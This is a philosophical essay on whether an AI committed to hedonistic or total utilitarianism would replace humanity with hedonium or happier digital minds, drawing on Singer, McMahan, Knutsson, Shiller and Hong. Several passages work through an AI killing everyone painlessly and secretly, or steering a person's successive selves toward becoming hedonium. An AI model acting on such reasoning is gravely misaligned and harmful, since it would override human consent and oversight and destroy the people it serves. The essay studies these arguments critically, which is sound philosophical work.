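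The claim is hard to accept in full. If the same were true of pain, a second year of identical torture would not make a life any worse. The claim also does little to prevent uniform hedonium, because the AI could give each mind one perfect experience and then create another mind, for which the experience would be new.

Variety between lives is a bigger obstacle. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if diversity is morally important, a future of identical lives, each optimised for welfare, could lose almost all its value. This could be true even if, as Bostrom argues, every copy has its own experience, because someone who values diversity might see little gain after the first few. This is an objection to premise 2, because duplicating a life doesn't make any copy less happy. Total welfare is therefore just as high, but on this view the value of an outcome also depends on diversity.

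A universe that contained every worthwhile kind of mind would presumably include human minds, so an AI that valued diversity might give us some protection. But it could preserve our kind by running a few simulated villages, which would not need to contain anyone alive today.

### What the AI would build if hedonism were false

If an AI concludes that welfare includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, it would no longer want to build bare reward circuitry, but it would still look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most welfare. Replacing humans still increases the total by (d − h)r if d and h now measure this richer welfare and d remains larger than h. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that friendship, love and artistic achievement could have upper limits as high as those for pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect digital minds to surpass us in such goods.

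Some of the arguments against hedonium could also be used against us. Kraut believes that adults can have better lives than children because their powers have matured. A mind whose powers kept developing far beyond an adult's might have a still better life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's reply about rationality also applies to Kraut's idea of higher goods, since some minds might enjoy goods as far above human love and knowledge as those are above an oyster's pleasure. Crisp tries to cast doubt on the value of achievement by asking what writing *War and Peace* is compared with creating the universe, but people who still count achievement as a good have to accept the comparison.

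According to some versions of perfectionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, knowledge and similar goods benefit us because they perfect our nature. This view could protect humans from replacement only if perfecting human nature matters more than perfecting the nature of some other being. Even then, the AI would have reason to create humans who were healthier, wiser and more loving than we are, and to give them the resources that now keep us alive.

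## Whether one being may be replaced by a happier one

On the total view, the only loss in ending a life is the welfare it would still have contained, so another life with as much welfare fully makes up for it. This claim, called replaceability, began as a defence of eating meat. It would also permit an AI to take the resources that keep a human alive and use them for a happier mind.

### A defence of bacon

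In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody gains more from people's appetite for bacon than the pig does, since farmers would otherwise breed no pigs. The philosopher Peter Singer reconstructs the reasoning in *Taking Life* (2011), an extract from his book *Practical Ethics*. People who eat meat cause an animal's death, but they also cause farmers to breed another. If the new animal's life is as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's life would have been, the argument goes, nothing has been lost. The writer Michael Pollan has revived this defence of eating meat, though he condemns factory farms, where the animals' lives may not be pleasant.

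*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways in which a good life could offset an early death. In the first, each animal is better off with a short, happy life than with none. In the second, the death harms the animal, but the life of the animal that replaces it makes up for that harm from the point of view of the world. The first could apply to Stephen's pig, which would not exist without the demand for bacon. Only the second could apply to hedonium, because humans do not owe their existence to an AI's demand for matter.

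A hedonistic utilitarian's verdict on replacement depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose a cow has five good years ahead of her, each with a welfare of 10, and a farmer will breed a second cow only if he kills the first. The second cow would have six such years. On the total view, both cows' welfare counts, so killing the first is better by 10 (60 rather than 50). On what Singer calls the "prior existence" view, we should count only beings who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. The second cow's 60 then doesn't count, so killing the first is worse by 50.

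Singer says that on the total view, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one didn't matter so long as its contents passed into another without spilling. Critics use this image against utilitarianism. Singer warns against taking it too seriously, since pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist outside a conscious being. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because a utilitarian can agree that every pleasure must belong to someone and still hold that it makes no difference to whom.

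Singer also draws conclusions from the argument that defenders of meat would not like. Mice need much less food than people, so if only the amount of happiness matters, we might have to remove almost all humans to make room for far more happy mice. If replaceability holds for animals, it must also hold for humans with similar minds. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each child as an organ donor, genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them, and the sale of their organs pays for the next generation of clones. Like the pigs in Stephen's remark, the clones would not exist without the demand for their bodies.

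### Why Singer gave up the prior existence view

The prior existence view would rule out all of these replacements, but Singer thinks an example of Parfit's shows the view is inadequate. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a disability unless she takes a harmless pill. A second woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives within the next three months will have the same disability, untreatable in this case, but that a child she conceives later will not. Either child would have a life worth living. If the first woman refuses the pill and the second refuses to wait, both seem to do wrong. Yet the second woman's child has no complaint, because if she had waited she would have had a different child, so the prior existence view can't explain what she did wrong.

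Singer makes the same point about climate policy. A society that keeps burning cheap fuel changes who meets whom and who has children together, so the people who suffer the effects centuries later would not otherwise have existed.

In *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) agrees that such cases count against the prior existence view but denies that they support replacement. The second woman will have one child whatever she decides, whereas replacing someone means creating a being when the alternative is to create nobody. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a person who will live to 60. Each act provides 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. A total utilitarian has to believe this, other things being equal. People who don't believe it can still care how well future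 generations live without treating a new life as a substitute for an existing one.

### Singer's exemption for self-conscious beings

Singer wanted to accept replaceability for some animals but not for people. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings without self-consciousness and the prior existence view to beings with it, but dropped the idea in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. His main argument relied on preference utilitarianism. A being that has no idea of itself as existing over time can't want to go on living. Singer argues that if it dies in its sleep and another takes its place, from the perspective of its own awareness this is no different from falling asleep and waking up. A person may want to finish a degree, raise children or simply stay alive, and the birth of somebody else does not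 satisfy those wishes.

The philosopher Lori Gruen questioned where the line falls. A cow walking towards greener grass has an interest in reaching it, and therefore in staying alive until she does, even if she has no concept of death. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer accepted that the distinction isn't clear-cut. Adult humans are plainly on the protected side, so the important issue for them is whether the protection works.

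The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a being's desire to live doesn't protect it from replacement. If other people's preferences can outweigh that desire, he asked, why can't newly created preferences do so? Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this "debit" view, a new preference is like a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. An AI would then achieve nothing by creating any number of minds that want only for fourteen stars to exist.

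The debit view implies that it would be better if nobody had ever been born, because everyone has some unsatisfied wishes and so every life leaves a debit. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He compares a universe without sentient life to one in which billions of people enjoy love, meaningful work and great art but cannot satisfy all their desires, and the second seems obviously better to him. But he admits that it is unclear what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

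McMahan shows that this is a serious problem. If no amount of the second kind of value can outweigh a frustrated preference, it is wrong to have children, since every child will have frustrated preferences. If some amount can, then enough happy new people can outweigh one person's desire to stay alive. For example, if frustrating this desire counts as −1,000 and each new life adds 50, twenty-one new lives would justify the killing. Singer's exemption would make it harder to justify replacing a person, but an AI with several galaxies could easily create enough happy minds to justify it.

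In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek adopted hedonism, which removes even this obstacle. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes their statement that self-awareness has no intrinsic significance for a hedonist. They wrote that self-aware beings might be capable of greater pleasure, but presumably also of greater misery. McMahan thinks the switch to hedonism matters less than it appears. A hedonist who held the prior-existence view would reject replacement, while a preference utilitarian who counts newly created preferences has to accept it. In the argument for hedonium, the dispute is therefore mainly about premise 2, the total view, rather than premise 1.

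### Višak's objection to compensation

In *Killing Happy Animals*, Višak (2013) challenges replaceability from within utilitarianism. She denies that coming into existence benefits a being, and concludes that the new animal's welfare can't compensate for the loss to the animal that died. The usual argument for the first claim is that a benefit leaves someone better off than they would otherwise have been, but someone who never exists is neither well nor badly off. On her view, the second cow's 60 in the earlier example doesn't compensate for the first cow's loss of 50.

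This reply completely blocks the argument for replacement. But if never existing can't be worse for someone than existing, it can't be better either, so the only reason not to create a being whose life would be pure misery could be its effects on others. McMahan considers this unacceptable.

The prior existence view also protects us only partly. An AI that followed it would have to ignore the happiness of minds that would exist only if it killed us, but would still count the happiness of minds that will exist anyway. If it had already filled Mars with blissful minds and could use the Earth's matter to prolong their lives, their gains would count and might exceed our losses, which would make them utility monsters.

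*Against Animal Replaceability* offers utilitarians another way to reject replacement. It argues that only a consequence of a bad act can compensate for it, and that the new animal's life is a consequence of killing one animal and breeding another, not of the killing alone. This might be a problem for a farmer who defends each act separately. But an AI can choose between whole plans, and the plan that includes both acts still produces more total happiness.

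### Reasons against killing that require survivors

Hedonists usually explain why killing people is wrong by pointing to its effects on others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention the unhappiness of those close to the victim and other people's fear of being killed. A society where people often kill one another is also insecure, which makes it hard to cooperate or plan ahead. These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to commit murder in ordinary life, but they don't obviously apply to a murder nobody discovers. Zuolo concludes that neither Singer's preference theory nor his hedonism can solve this old problem of secret killings.

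If everyone dies at once, painlessly and without warning, these reasons no longer apply, because nobody has time to be afraid and nobody is left to grieve or feel insecure. Suppose that killing one person destroys 30 units of their future welfare and causes 20 units of grief and fear among the survivors, for a total loss of 50. If the AI kills all eight billion people in the same instant, the loss is only 30 per person, so by this count each of those deaths is less bad than a single murder.

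The new minds might fear that the AI will one day replace them too, but it could design them without that fear. The only remaining loss is the welfare that the victims would have had, and hedonium more than makes up for it. The indirect reasons against killing therefore give a hedonistic AI grounds to kill quickly and secretly, but not to refrain from killing.

### Knutsson's comparison with negative utilitarianism

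Knutsson's "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone kills everybody and replaces them with beings who have slightly more welfare in total, comes from a paper about a different theory, negative utilitarianism, which holds that we should only minimise suffering. Critics of negative utilitarianism have long objected that it would oblige anyone who could painlessly kill every sentient being to do so, because the dead don't suffer. Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument. Ingemar Hedenius made it in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. It applies even to a paradise whose inhabitants would otherwise have a little mild and brief suffering.

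Many who find this objection convincing prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that the objection applies at least as strongly to their theory, since it implies that killing everyone in Suboptimal Earth would be right. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson claims only that people can't reject negative utilitarianism because it would justify mass killing and then keep traditional utilitarianism without explaining the difference, so he doesn't have to show that either implication is acceptable.

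Negative utilitarianism might differ from traditional utilitarianism by calling for killing in more situations. But Knutsson points out that in some situations only the traditional theory calls for it. Suppose our future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while our replacements would have 1,000 of happiness and 400 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 600, so a traditional utilitarian should replace us. A negative utilitarian should not, because suffering would increase tenfold. It is unclear how anyone could count the possible situations of each kind to find out which theory calls for killing more often.

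Knutsson also thinks killing is easiest to accept when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating extra happiness doesn't seem a serious enough reason to kill. This contrast is persuasive, but it gives negative utilitarians only limited help, since most people are neither in agony nor attacking anyone.

A traditional utilitarian could instead try to make the outcome sound attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who is one, imagines a starry sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot, and asks why we shouldn't step down for such beings, just as the old make way for the young. Knutsson allows that Tännsjö may mean a peaceful, gradual succession, but replies that a negative utilitarian could just as easily describe future tortures and ask why we shouldn't step down to prevent them.

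The most practical defence is that killing everyone would almost never be the best act, because utilitarians of both kinds have reason to compromise with people who have other values. Knutsson adds an argument from decision theory. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason alike, so an agent that decides to kill everyone should raise its estimate of how often others act in ways it would disapprove of. These considerations might restrain an AI, but Knutsson notes that they are equally good defences of both theories.

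In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, a 2019 forum discussion of the paper, one participant called replacing everyone monomaniacal and overconfident. He thought even completely convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance not to do it. Knutsson replied with the case of a totalitarian leader who can dominate everyone else on Earth and has the technology to kill and replace them. Such a commitment is useful to an agent that needs other people's trust, but the leader no longer needs that trust, and neither would a superintelligence without rivals.

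McMahan thinks the most reliable protection against replacement lies outside utilitarianism. He argues that we have a stronger reason to respect an existing person's interest in staying alive than to create someone with equally good prospects. But a large enough number of happy new people could still outweigh that interest, so he adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. The constraint isn't absolute. He accepts that extreme conditions could in principle justify replacing a person, but is satisfied that this will never happen in practice. An AI that has to choose between one planet of humans and galaxies full of hedonium might face such conditions.

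### Shiller's extinction without killing

McMahan's constraint does not rule out a proposal in which nobody dies early. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer the extinction of humanity to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. He rules out forcing this on people or asking anyone to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before.

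Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the capacity to fall in love or write novels. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could fulfil. Under his "Future Beneficence Principle", we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, even if our choice changes who will exist. He concludes that we should leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures, since they would have better lives and use resources more efficiently. He argues that this would be good and decent of us, but doesn't say whether it is an obligation.

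In support of his first assumption, Shiller argues that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so a machine with the right structure should act as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to believe that it also feels as we do. He accepts that one can reasonably doubt whether we could ever know this, but says that such doubts do not affect the moral question. In practice they matter a great deal, because if we were wrong, the last humans would leave behind a world in which nobody felt anything and nobody could correct the mistake. A total utilitarian might take the risk anyway. If an artificial future with feeling would be ten times as good as the human one, then even with a 50% chance that the machines would feel nothing, its expected value would be five times that of the human future.

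The second assumption is less secure than Shiller suggests. He is probably right that intelligent beings needn't be cruel, but that doesn't mean we could easily avoid making them cruel. The designers would be humans with the failings he describes, and they might care more about making their creations profitable or obedient than happy. He deals better with the objection that imperfections give life depth. If obstacles are good for us, we could give artificial creatures the ideal number of them, and it would be remarkable luck if humans already had exactly that number.

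Shiller derives the Future Beneficence Principle from a principle that is harder to deny: we shouldn't improve our own lives if doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't make particular future people better or worse off. We can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less. Shiller therefore sees little difference between refusing to make the future worse and making it better. He adds that most large policies will have both good and bad effects in the distant future. If we had a strong reason to avoid the bad effects but none to produce the good ones, we might have to reject policies that do much more good than harm.

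These arguments are strongest when the number of beings stays the same, as when a couple chooses between having a human child and an artificial one. If the same farmland and energy could support a hundred artificial creatures for every human, we also need to know whether extra beings make a future better, which the principle alone doesn't establish.

The condition that we must give up little is also hard to meet. Shiller thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have artificial companions. He also compares attachment to one's species to bias towards one's own race or sex. But a woman who longs for a human child loses something by not having one, whether or not her longing is biased. Shiller allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle her to have the child. If even a small minority used this right in every generation, humanity would not die out.

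Shiller accepts that we could keep a few small human communities for diversity. In a world of trillions of happy artificial beings, ending the last human communities would hardly be a great improvement, so his principle supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction. He also considers improving existing humans, but expects building new minds to be easier.

### Killing, dying out and never creating successors

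Replaceability tends to blur the difference between three acts: killing humans to replace them, letting humanity die out and be succeeded, and declining to create successors. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of welfare if humanity carries on alone. It will contain 10,000 if an AI kills everyone today and starts making hedonium, and 9,990 if the AI waits for humans to die out peacefully over two centuries before using their resources. On the total view, killing everyone is the best of the three, dying out is slightly worse and carrying on alone is far worse. An AI that accepted all six premises would therefore not wait for Shiller's peaceful extinction, unless the risk involved in killing us would lose more expected welfare than the delay.

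Killing people takes away years they would have lived and wanted to live, while dying out need not shorten anyone's life. Causing humanity to die out could still be wrong, for instance if the AI secretly sterilised everyone. One can also accept artificial successors without accepting Shiller's conclusion. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They would create artificial successors only if something like climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink of extinction. The successors would then preserve some of what was valuable about humans, whereas Shiller sees the successors' better lives as a reason for humans to die out.

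If we decline to create successors, nobody dies and humanity can continue. *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres 2014) compares not creating a superintelligence far happier than us to a pre-emptive strike against it. The reasoning is that human extinction is terrible largely because it prevents future lives of great value, and deciding not to build the superintelligence would prevent its life too. On the total view the comparison is fair, since both choices leave out welfare that would have added to the total. But only the strike has a victim, because a superintelligence that nobody builds has no life to lose. Someone who agrees with McMahan that we have some reason to create happy beings can accept that Torres's consideration is real and still think it much weaker than the reason not to kill anyone. People who decline to build successors can also change their minds later, which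 they can't do once they are extinct.

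## Enhancing existing humans or replacing them

An AI trying to increase welfare could also make existing people far happier. Nobody would have to die, and most people would presumably welcome the change. If happier humans yielded as much welfare per unit of resources as hedonium, premise 4 would be false and the AI would have no reason to replace us.

### What a much happier human life could be like

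Pearce proposes using biotechnology to raise people's hedonic set-point, the level of happiness they tend to return to after good or bad events. Their moods would still vary, but even their worst moments would be better than the best anyone can experience today. He calls this "gradients of bliss". Pearce wants to keep this variation because he thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad. Someone whose brain rewarded them constantly would be equally pleased with right and wrong answers.

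Pearce suggests that raising people's hedonic set-point appeals to them, while utilitronium appeals to almost no one, because a person with a higher set-point would keep most of their values, memories and preferences. If an AI turned the same person into utilitronium, the bliss wouldn't seem to be theirs. Pearce is unsure whether this reaction is sound. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it, and he asks whether anyone should want a far greater ecstasy to stop. However, people who lose their sense of self during an orgasm expect it to return within seconds.

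Bostrom (2008) describes a broader kind of enhancement in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being whose healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He imagines you changing gradually, starting with your bad knee healing and your hearing new layers of structure in music. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms and talk to your friends in a language that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people alive today.

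Uploading would go further by scanning a person's brain and running the same computations on a computer. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) quotes a list of its advantages from a document Bostrom wrote for the transhumanist movement. Uploads would not age, could keep backup copies of themselves, and would probably be easier to improve radically than a living brain.

Bostrom's 2008 essay deliberately leaves out the resources that enhancement would require. But an AI that accepted the total view would have to consider whether those resources would produce more welfare elsewhere.

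### Why an enhanced human may be a poor use of resources

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why making biological humans much happier may have greater drawbacks than building happy digital minds. Brain surgery or extensive fine-tuning with drugs may be expensive or infeasible, at least in the near term, and more radical changes might destroy a person's identity or other features of human nature that we value.

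The resources needed for treatment would probably matter less to a superintelligence, which could find more efficient methods and might need to treat a very long-lived person only once. It would be harder to avoid using resources to keep humans alive. Shiller points out that a human body needs a certain number of calories however happy the person is, and that people have already turned a large part of the Earth's surface into farmland. He also notes that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. Human traits result from complex interactions between genes and environment, so removing one flaw might create a larger problem elsewhere.

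Suppose one unit of resources can support one ordinary human with a welfare of 1, one enhanced human with a welfare of 50, or ten digital minds with a welfare of 100 each. The totals are 1, 50 and 1,000. On the total view, enhancing the human is much better than doing nothing, but replacing them with digital minds is better by a further 950.

Enhancement can match replacement only if the enhanced human also yields a welfare of 1,000 per unit of resources. The human could reach a welfare of 1,000 on one unit, or keep a welfare of 50 while using a twentieth of a unit. Uploading might reduce the resources a human needs. If an uploaded human needs only a tenth of a unit, like the digital minds, and has a welfare of 50, one unit supports ten uploads with a total welfare of 500. The AI would still get twice as much welfare from minds it designed for the purpose. If each upload's welfare rose to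 100, the totals would be equal, and the AI would choose whichever procedure used fewer resources.

Pearce would dispute the figure for digital minds. In a 2025 interview on HedWeb, he says he believes that no classical digital computer can solve the binding problem, the problem of how separate processes combine into a single experience. If he is right, the ten digital minds may have no welfare, in which case the enhanced human would have more. But cultured brain tissue that only feels pleasure would still be an alternative to enhanced humans.

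In another piece on HedWeb, Pearce writes that classical utilitarianism would require even a blissful super-civilisation to give way to utilitronium, though his own negative utilitarianism would not. He does think that gradients of bliss have a practical advantage over permanent ecstasy, because they leave people able to respond to information and so to look after the universe. This advantage matters less if an AI looks after the universe instead.

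### Efficiency and survival

To get 1,000 units of welfare from a human, an AI would have to remove whatever uses resources without producing enough pleasure, perhaps including childhood memories, long projects and concern for particular friends. The person may not survive these changes, but leaving enough in place to keep them recognisable would also leave them inefficient.

Bostrom's conditions for surviving enhancement clarify the first half of the dilemma. He imagines Joe Bloggs turning into Joseph Haydn, who has a better life. This might still be bad for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and so might cease to exist. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman needn't be like this. The case for survival is strongest if the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and the change fits into their life story. They should also keep their memories,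 many of their desires and relationships, and their old capacities, which they should sometimes use.

Several of these conditions use resources. The AI has to store memories that may add little pleasure and run faculties it would otherwise delete. If the person is to keep her relationships, it also has to keep her friends in a form she can still recognise.

Bostrom doesn't require every condition to be met. He points out that you have changed enormously since infancy, and nobody considers growing up a misfortune. This is a good reply to the view that a large change must destroy a person. But growing up mostly adds abilities, while becoming hedonium would remove them, and an adult has far more memories and plans to lose than an infant.

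Whether enhancement replaces a person also depends on what survival is. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) contrasts two views. On the intuitive view, identity is a further fact, separate from all the physical and psychological ones. If an AI replaces half your brain with silicon, either you will wake up afterwards or someone else will. Parfit defended the other view, that survival consists of psychological continuity, meaning that chains of similarity and causal dependence connect your mental states now with those of the later person. If the connection is only partial, there may be no answer to whether you survived, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest.

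Parfit's favoured version requires that the chain not branch. Suppose an AI uploads your mind to one computer. If the upload is continuous with you, it is you. If the AI also uploads your mind to a second computer, the uploads can't both be you, because they are two different people. Neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so you have ceased to exist, even though each upload is as closely connected to you as the single one would have been. Parfit thought it absurd to treat this double success as a death. He concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that continuity has a more modest value, which shrinks as the connections weaken.

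Schneider argues that you wouldn't survive uploading. If a machine scanned your brain and built a replica on another planet while leaving you unharmed, the replica would clearly not be you, and she argues that destroying your brain couldn't change this. Weir discusses a more hopeful argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. If engineers replaced 1% of your brain with a circuit that did the same job, you would presumably survive, and each later replacement seems no more dangerous than the first. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, the circuits would keep the brain working, but this helps Chalmers's argument only if a working brain is enough for the same person to survive, which is what he set out to prove.

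A superintelligence might not be able to tell whether an enhanced person is still the same person. Weir argues that if identity is a further fact, beyond the facts about brains and minds, no amount of computing power can derive it from them. The safest policy would then be to change people as little as possible. If Parfit is right, someone who values continuity also has reason to prefer small changes, because they preserve more of it. On both views, the changes that would make a human as efficient as hedonium are the hardest to justify for that human's sake.

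### A series of small improvements that ends in hedonium

An AI might try to avoid the dilemma by enhancing people gradually. Suppose it offers a woman ten improvements. Each one doubles her welfare and replaces a tenth of her original memories, aims and traits with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. After all ten, her welfare has risen from 1 to 1,024, but she has become hedonium, with nothing left of her original mind.

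A simple memory theory, on which you are whoever remembers your life, leads to a contradiction when applied to such a series. Schneider explains why with an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered a flogging he received as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. The theory implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but that the general isn't the boy, which is impossible. Parfit's chains avoid the contradiction because overlapping memories connect the general to the boy. But since each stage keeps nine-tenths of the mind before it, overlapping connections also seem to join the woman to the hedonium.

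Arguably, the chain breaks once too little of a mind remains, but it is hard to say at which step. Schneider asks transhumanists to explain which changes a person can survive, and warns that without an answer radical enhancement may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide". The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the first and last stages equivalent, just as some people are bald even though losing a single hair never makes someone bald.

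McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, proposes a measure that doesn't require a boundary. The strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how closely their present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. The blog post *stacking time relative interests* (2019) applies this to early death. An early embryo has no time-relative interest in its adult future because it has no psychology to connect it with that future, while a newborn has a weak interest because its connections are slight.

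We can apply the idea to the woman by multiplying her welfare at each stage by the share of her original mind that remains. This is cruder than McMahan's account, but it shows how losing more of her original mind can offset gains in welfare.

| Improvements made | Welfare | Original mind remaining | Strength of her present interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 50% | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 20% | 51.2 |
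| 9 | 512 | 10% | 51.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0% | 0 |

The woman has a strong interest in starting the series and in stopping after eight or nine improvements. On the total view, she should go on to the tenth. Different numbers would change the best place to stop, but she has no interest in the final bliss, however intense, if nothing connects her to it.

She might not stop in time. After nine improvements, the resulting mind has a welfare of 512. A tenth would double this and preserve 90% of that mind, so to that mind the step is worth 0.9 × 1,024, or about 922, which is more than the 512 it has without it. Every step can therefore be good for whoever takes it, even though the last stage is worth nothing to the woman who took the first. To protect her, the AI would have to set a limit at the beginning and keep to it even when her later selves wanted to continue.

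### Why it makes no difference who the happy mind used to be

Suppose an AI could either turn a woman into hedonium or kill her for her resources and build hedonium from an asteroid. If the hedonium would have a welfare of 1,024 in both cases and everything else is equal, the total view ranks the two outcomes equally, because on that view she is replaceable. Her history could matter indirectly if the hedonium enjoyed remembering it, but a false memory could be just as pleasant.

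A view that prefers enhancement must therefore value something that a new mind can't provide. Shulman and Bostrom mention giving extra weight, though not absolute priority, to benefits for existing people. In the example with totals of 50 and 1,000, this favors enhancing the human if their welfare counts more than 20 times as much as a new mind's. If the AI then discovers digital minds that are ten times as efficient, the weight must exceed 200, so any fixed weight stops favoring enhancement once digital minds become efficient enough.

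Absolute priority for existing people would not have this weakness, but like the prior existence view, it would give the AI little reason not to create miserable minds. Another option is to count the loss of the particular person as bad in itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when we could exchange them for better ones. An AI that accepted this could probably enhance everyone who wanted it, since existing people would need only a tiny part of the resources within its reach.

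### What consent would change

Most people think consent separates medical treatment from assault. On the total view, consent matters only through its effects, for instance because people who can refuse are less afraid. An AI that converts someone into hedonium produces just as much welfare if they refused, and more than it would by giving them a modest enhancement they agreed to.

Consent matters much more to someone who also accepts a constraint against killing or altering people without it. The woman could then stop after eight improvements or refuse them all. In an example from Bostrom, refusing might be wise because Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife, who strongly prefers that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman could make him healthier and cleverer but still be bad for him overall. Probably few people would choose to become hedonium, since Pearce expects the prospect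 to motivate only a rare "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. People who refused enhancement could still suffer if their enhanced neighbours became the morally superior beings Agar thinks we should not create.

Consent to the first improvement does not cover the tenth. An AI could also choose each change so that the resulting mind would want the next one. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar problem about digital minds designed to approve of arrangements that favour humans. They compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, and suggest that controlling someone's inclinations in such detail may be objectionable in itself. The worry seems greater for the woman, because by the tenth step the AI would be asking permission from a mind it had mostly designed.

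The AI could instead describe the whole series of improvements to her at the start and follow the wishes she has then. But she might not understand what she was turning down. Bostrom compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. She can't know what the later pleasures are like until she has gone through the improvements, and by then much of the person whose permission the AI needed is gone.

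## Which ways of adding up welfare favour replacement

Someone who wants to avoid replacement might give up premise 2, the claim that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. This helps only if another way of adding up welfare ranks a future with humans above one without them. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, found that none of the main candidates does this and proposed a new one that does.

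Hong assumes that only welfare makes an outcome good and that only an act's results make it right or wrong. He doesn't think the alternatives are obviously false, but he would consider it a shame if only people who reject these assumptions could belong to "Team Humanity". He also warns that ethicists who call replacement obligatory could themselves endanger humanity.

### Ten supers in place of one human

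Hong supposes that the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, which he calls "supers", each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing any happy human with ten such supers makes a population better if everyone else stays as they are.

Suppose the universe can support 100 humans. Swapping one human for ten supers leaves 99 humans and ten supers, which is better according to the principle. A second swap leaves 98 humans and twenty supers, which is better again. After 100 swaps, there are 1,000 supers and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than all the others. Anyone who prefers a mixture has to identify a swap that doesn't make the population better. The argument compares possible future populations, so it doesn't require anyone to die early.

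If a human has a welfare of 1, each swap replaces 1 unit of welfare with 1,000. On the total view, the population's value therefore rises from 100 to 1,099 after one swap and to 100,000 after the last. The average view ranks populations by average welfare, which rises from 1 to about 10 after one swap and to 100 after the last.

Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. It applies a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, to each individual's welfare and adds up the results. With the square root, the human counts for 1 and each super for 10, so replacing the human with ten supers still increases the total, but a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. Hong also considers an extreme version on which welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. Even then, the ten supers count for as much as ten of the happiest humans. A prioritarian can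 favour a human over a super who will exist anyway, but each swap creates ten new beings, and the first units of welfare in each of them count in full.

On critical-level views, a life with welfare w counts for w − c, where c is the critical level, so a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds c. The human counts for 1 − c and the ten supers for 1,000 − 10c, so these views favour the swap if c is below 111. A higher critical level would block the swap, but it would also exceed the supers' welfare of 100. Every life would then make the world worse, and the best future would be empty. If c is 120, for example, the human counts for −119 and the ten supers for −200, so the human is preferable only because it is one life rather than ten.

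Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended, work roughly like the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. They favour the swap because it raises both the total and the average. Hong points out that, in a universe already full of happy supers, these views imply that we should not let any more humans exist, even if they used no resources. One more human would add almost no value to such a large population and would lower its average welfare.

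Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, considers one giant mind instead of many supers. The monstrous conclusion is that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Unlike Nozick's utility monster, this individual lives alone and takes nothing from anyone, so neither harm nor inequality can explain what seems wrong. Parfit dismissed Nozick's monster as unimaginable. Stroppa replies that we can't picture Parfit's vast population of drab lives either, but that in both cases we can understand the thought that no amount would be enough.

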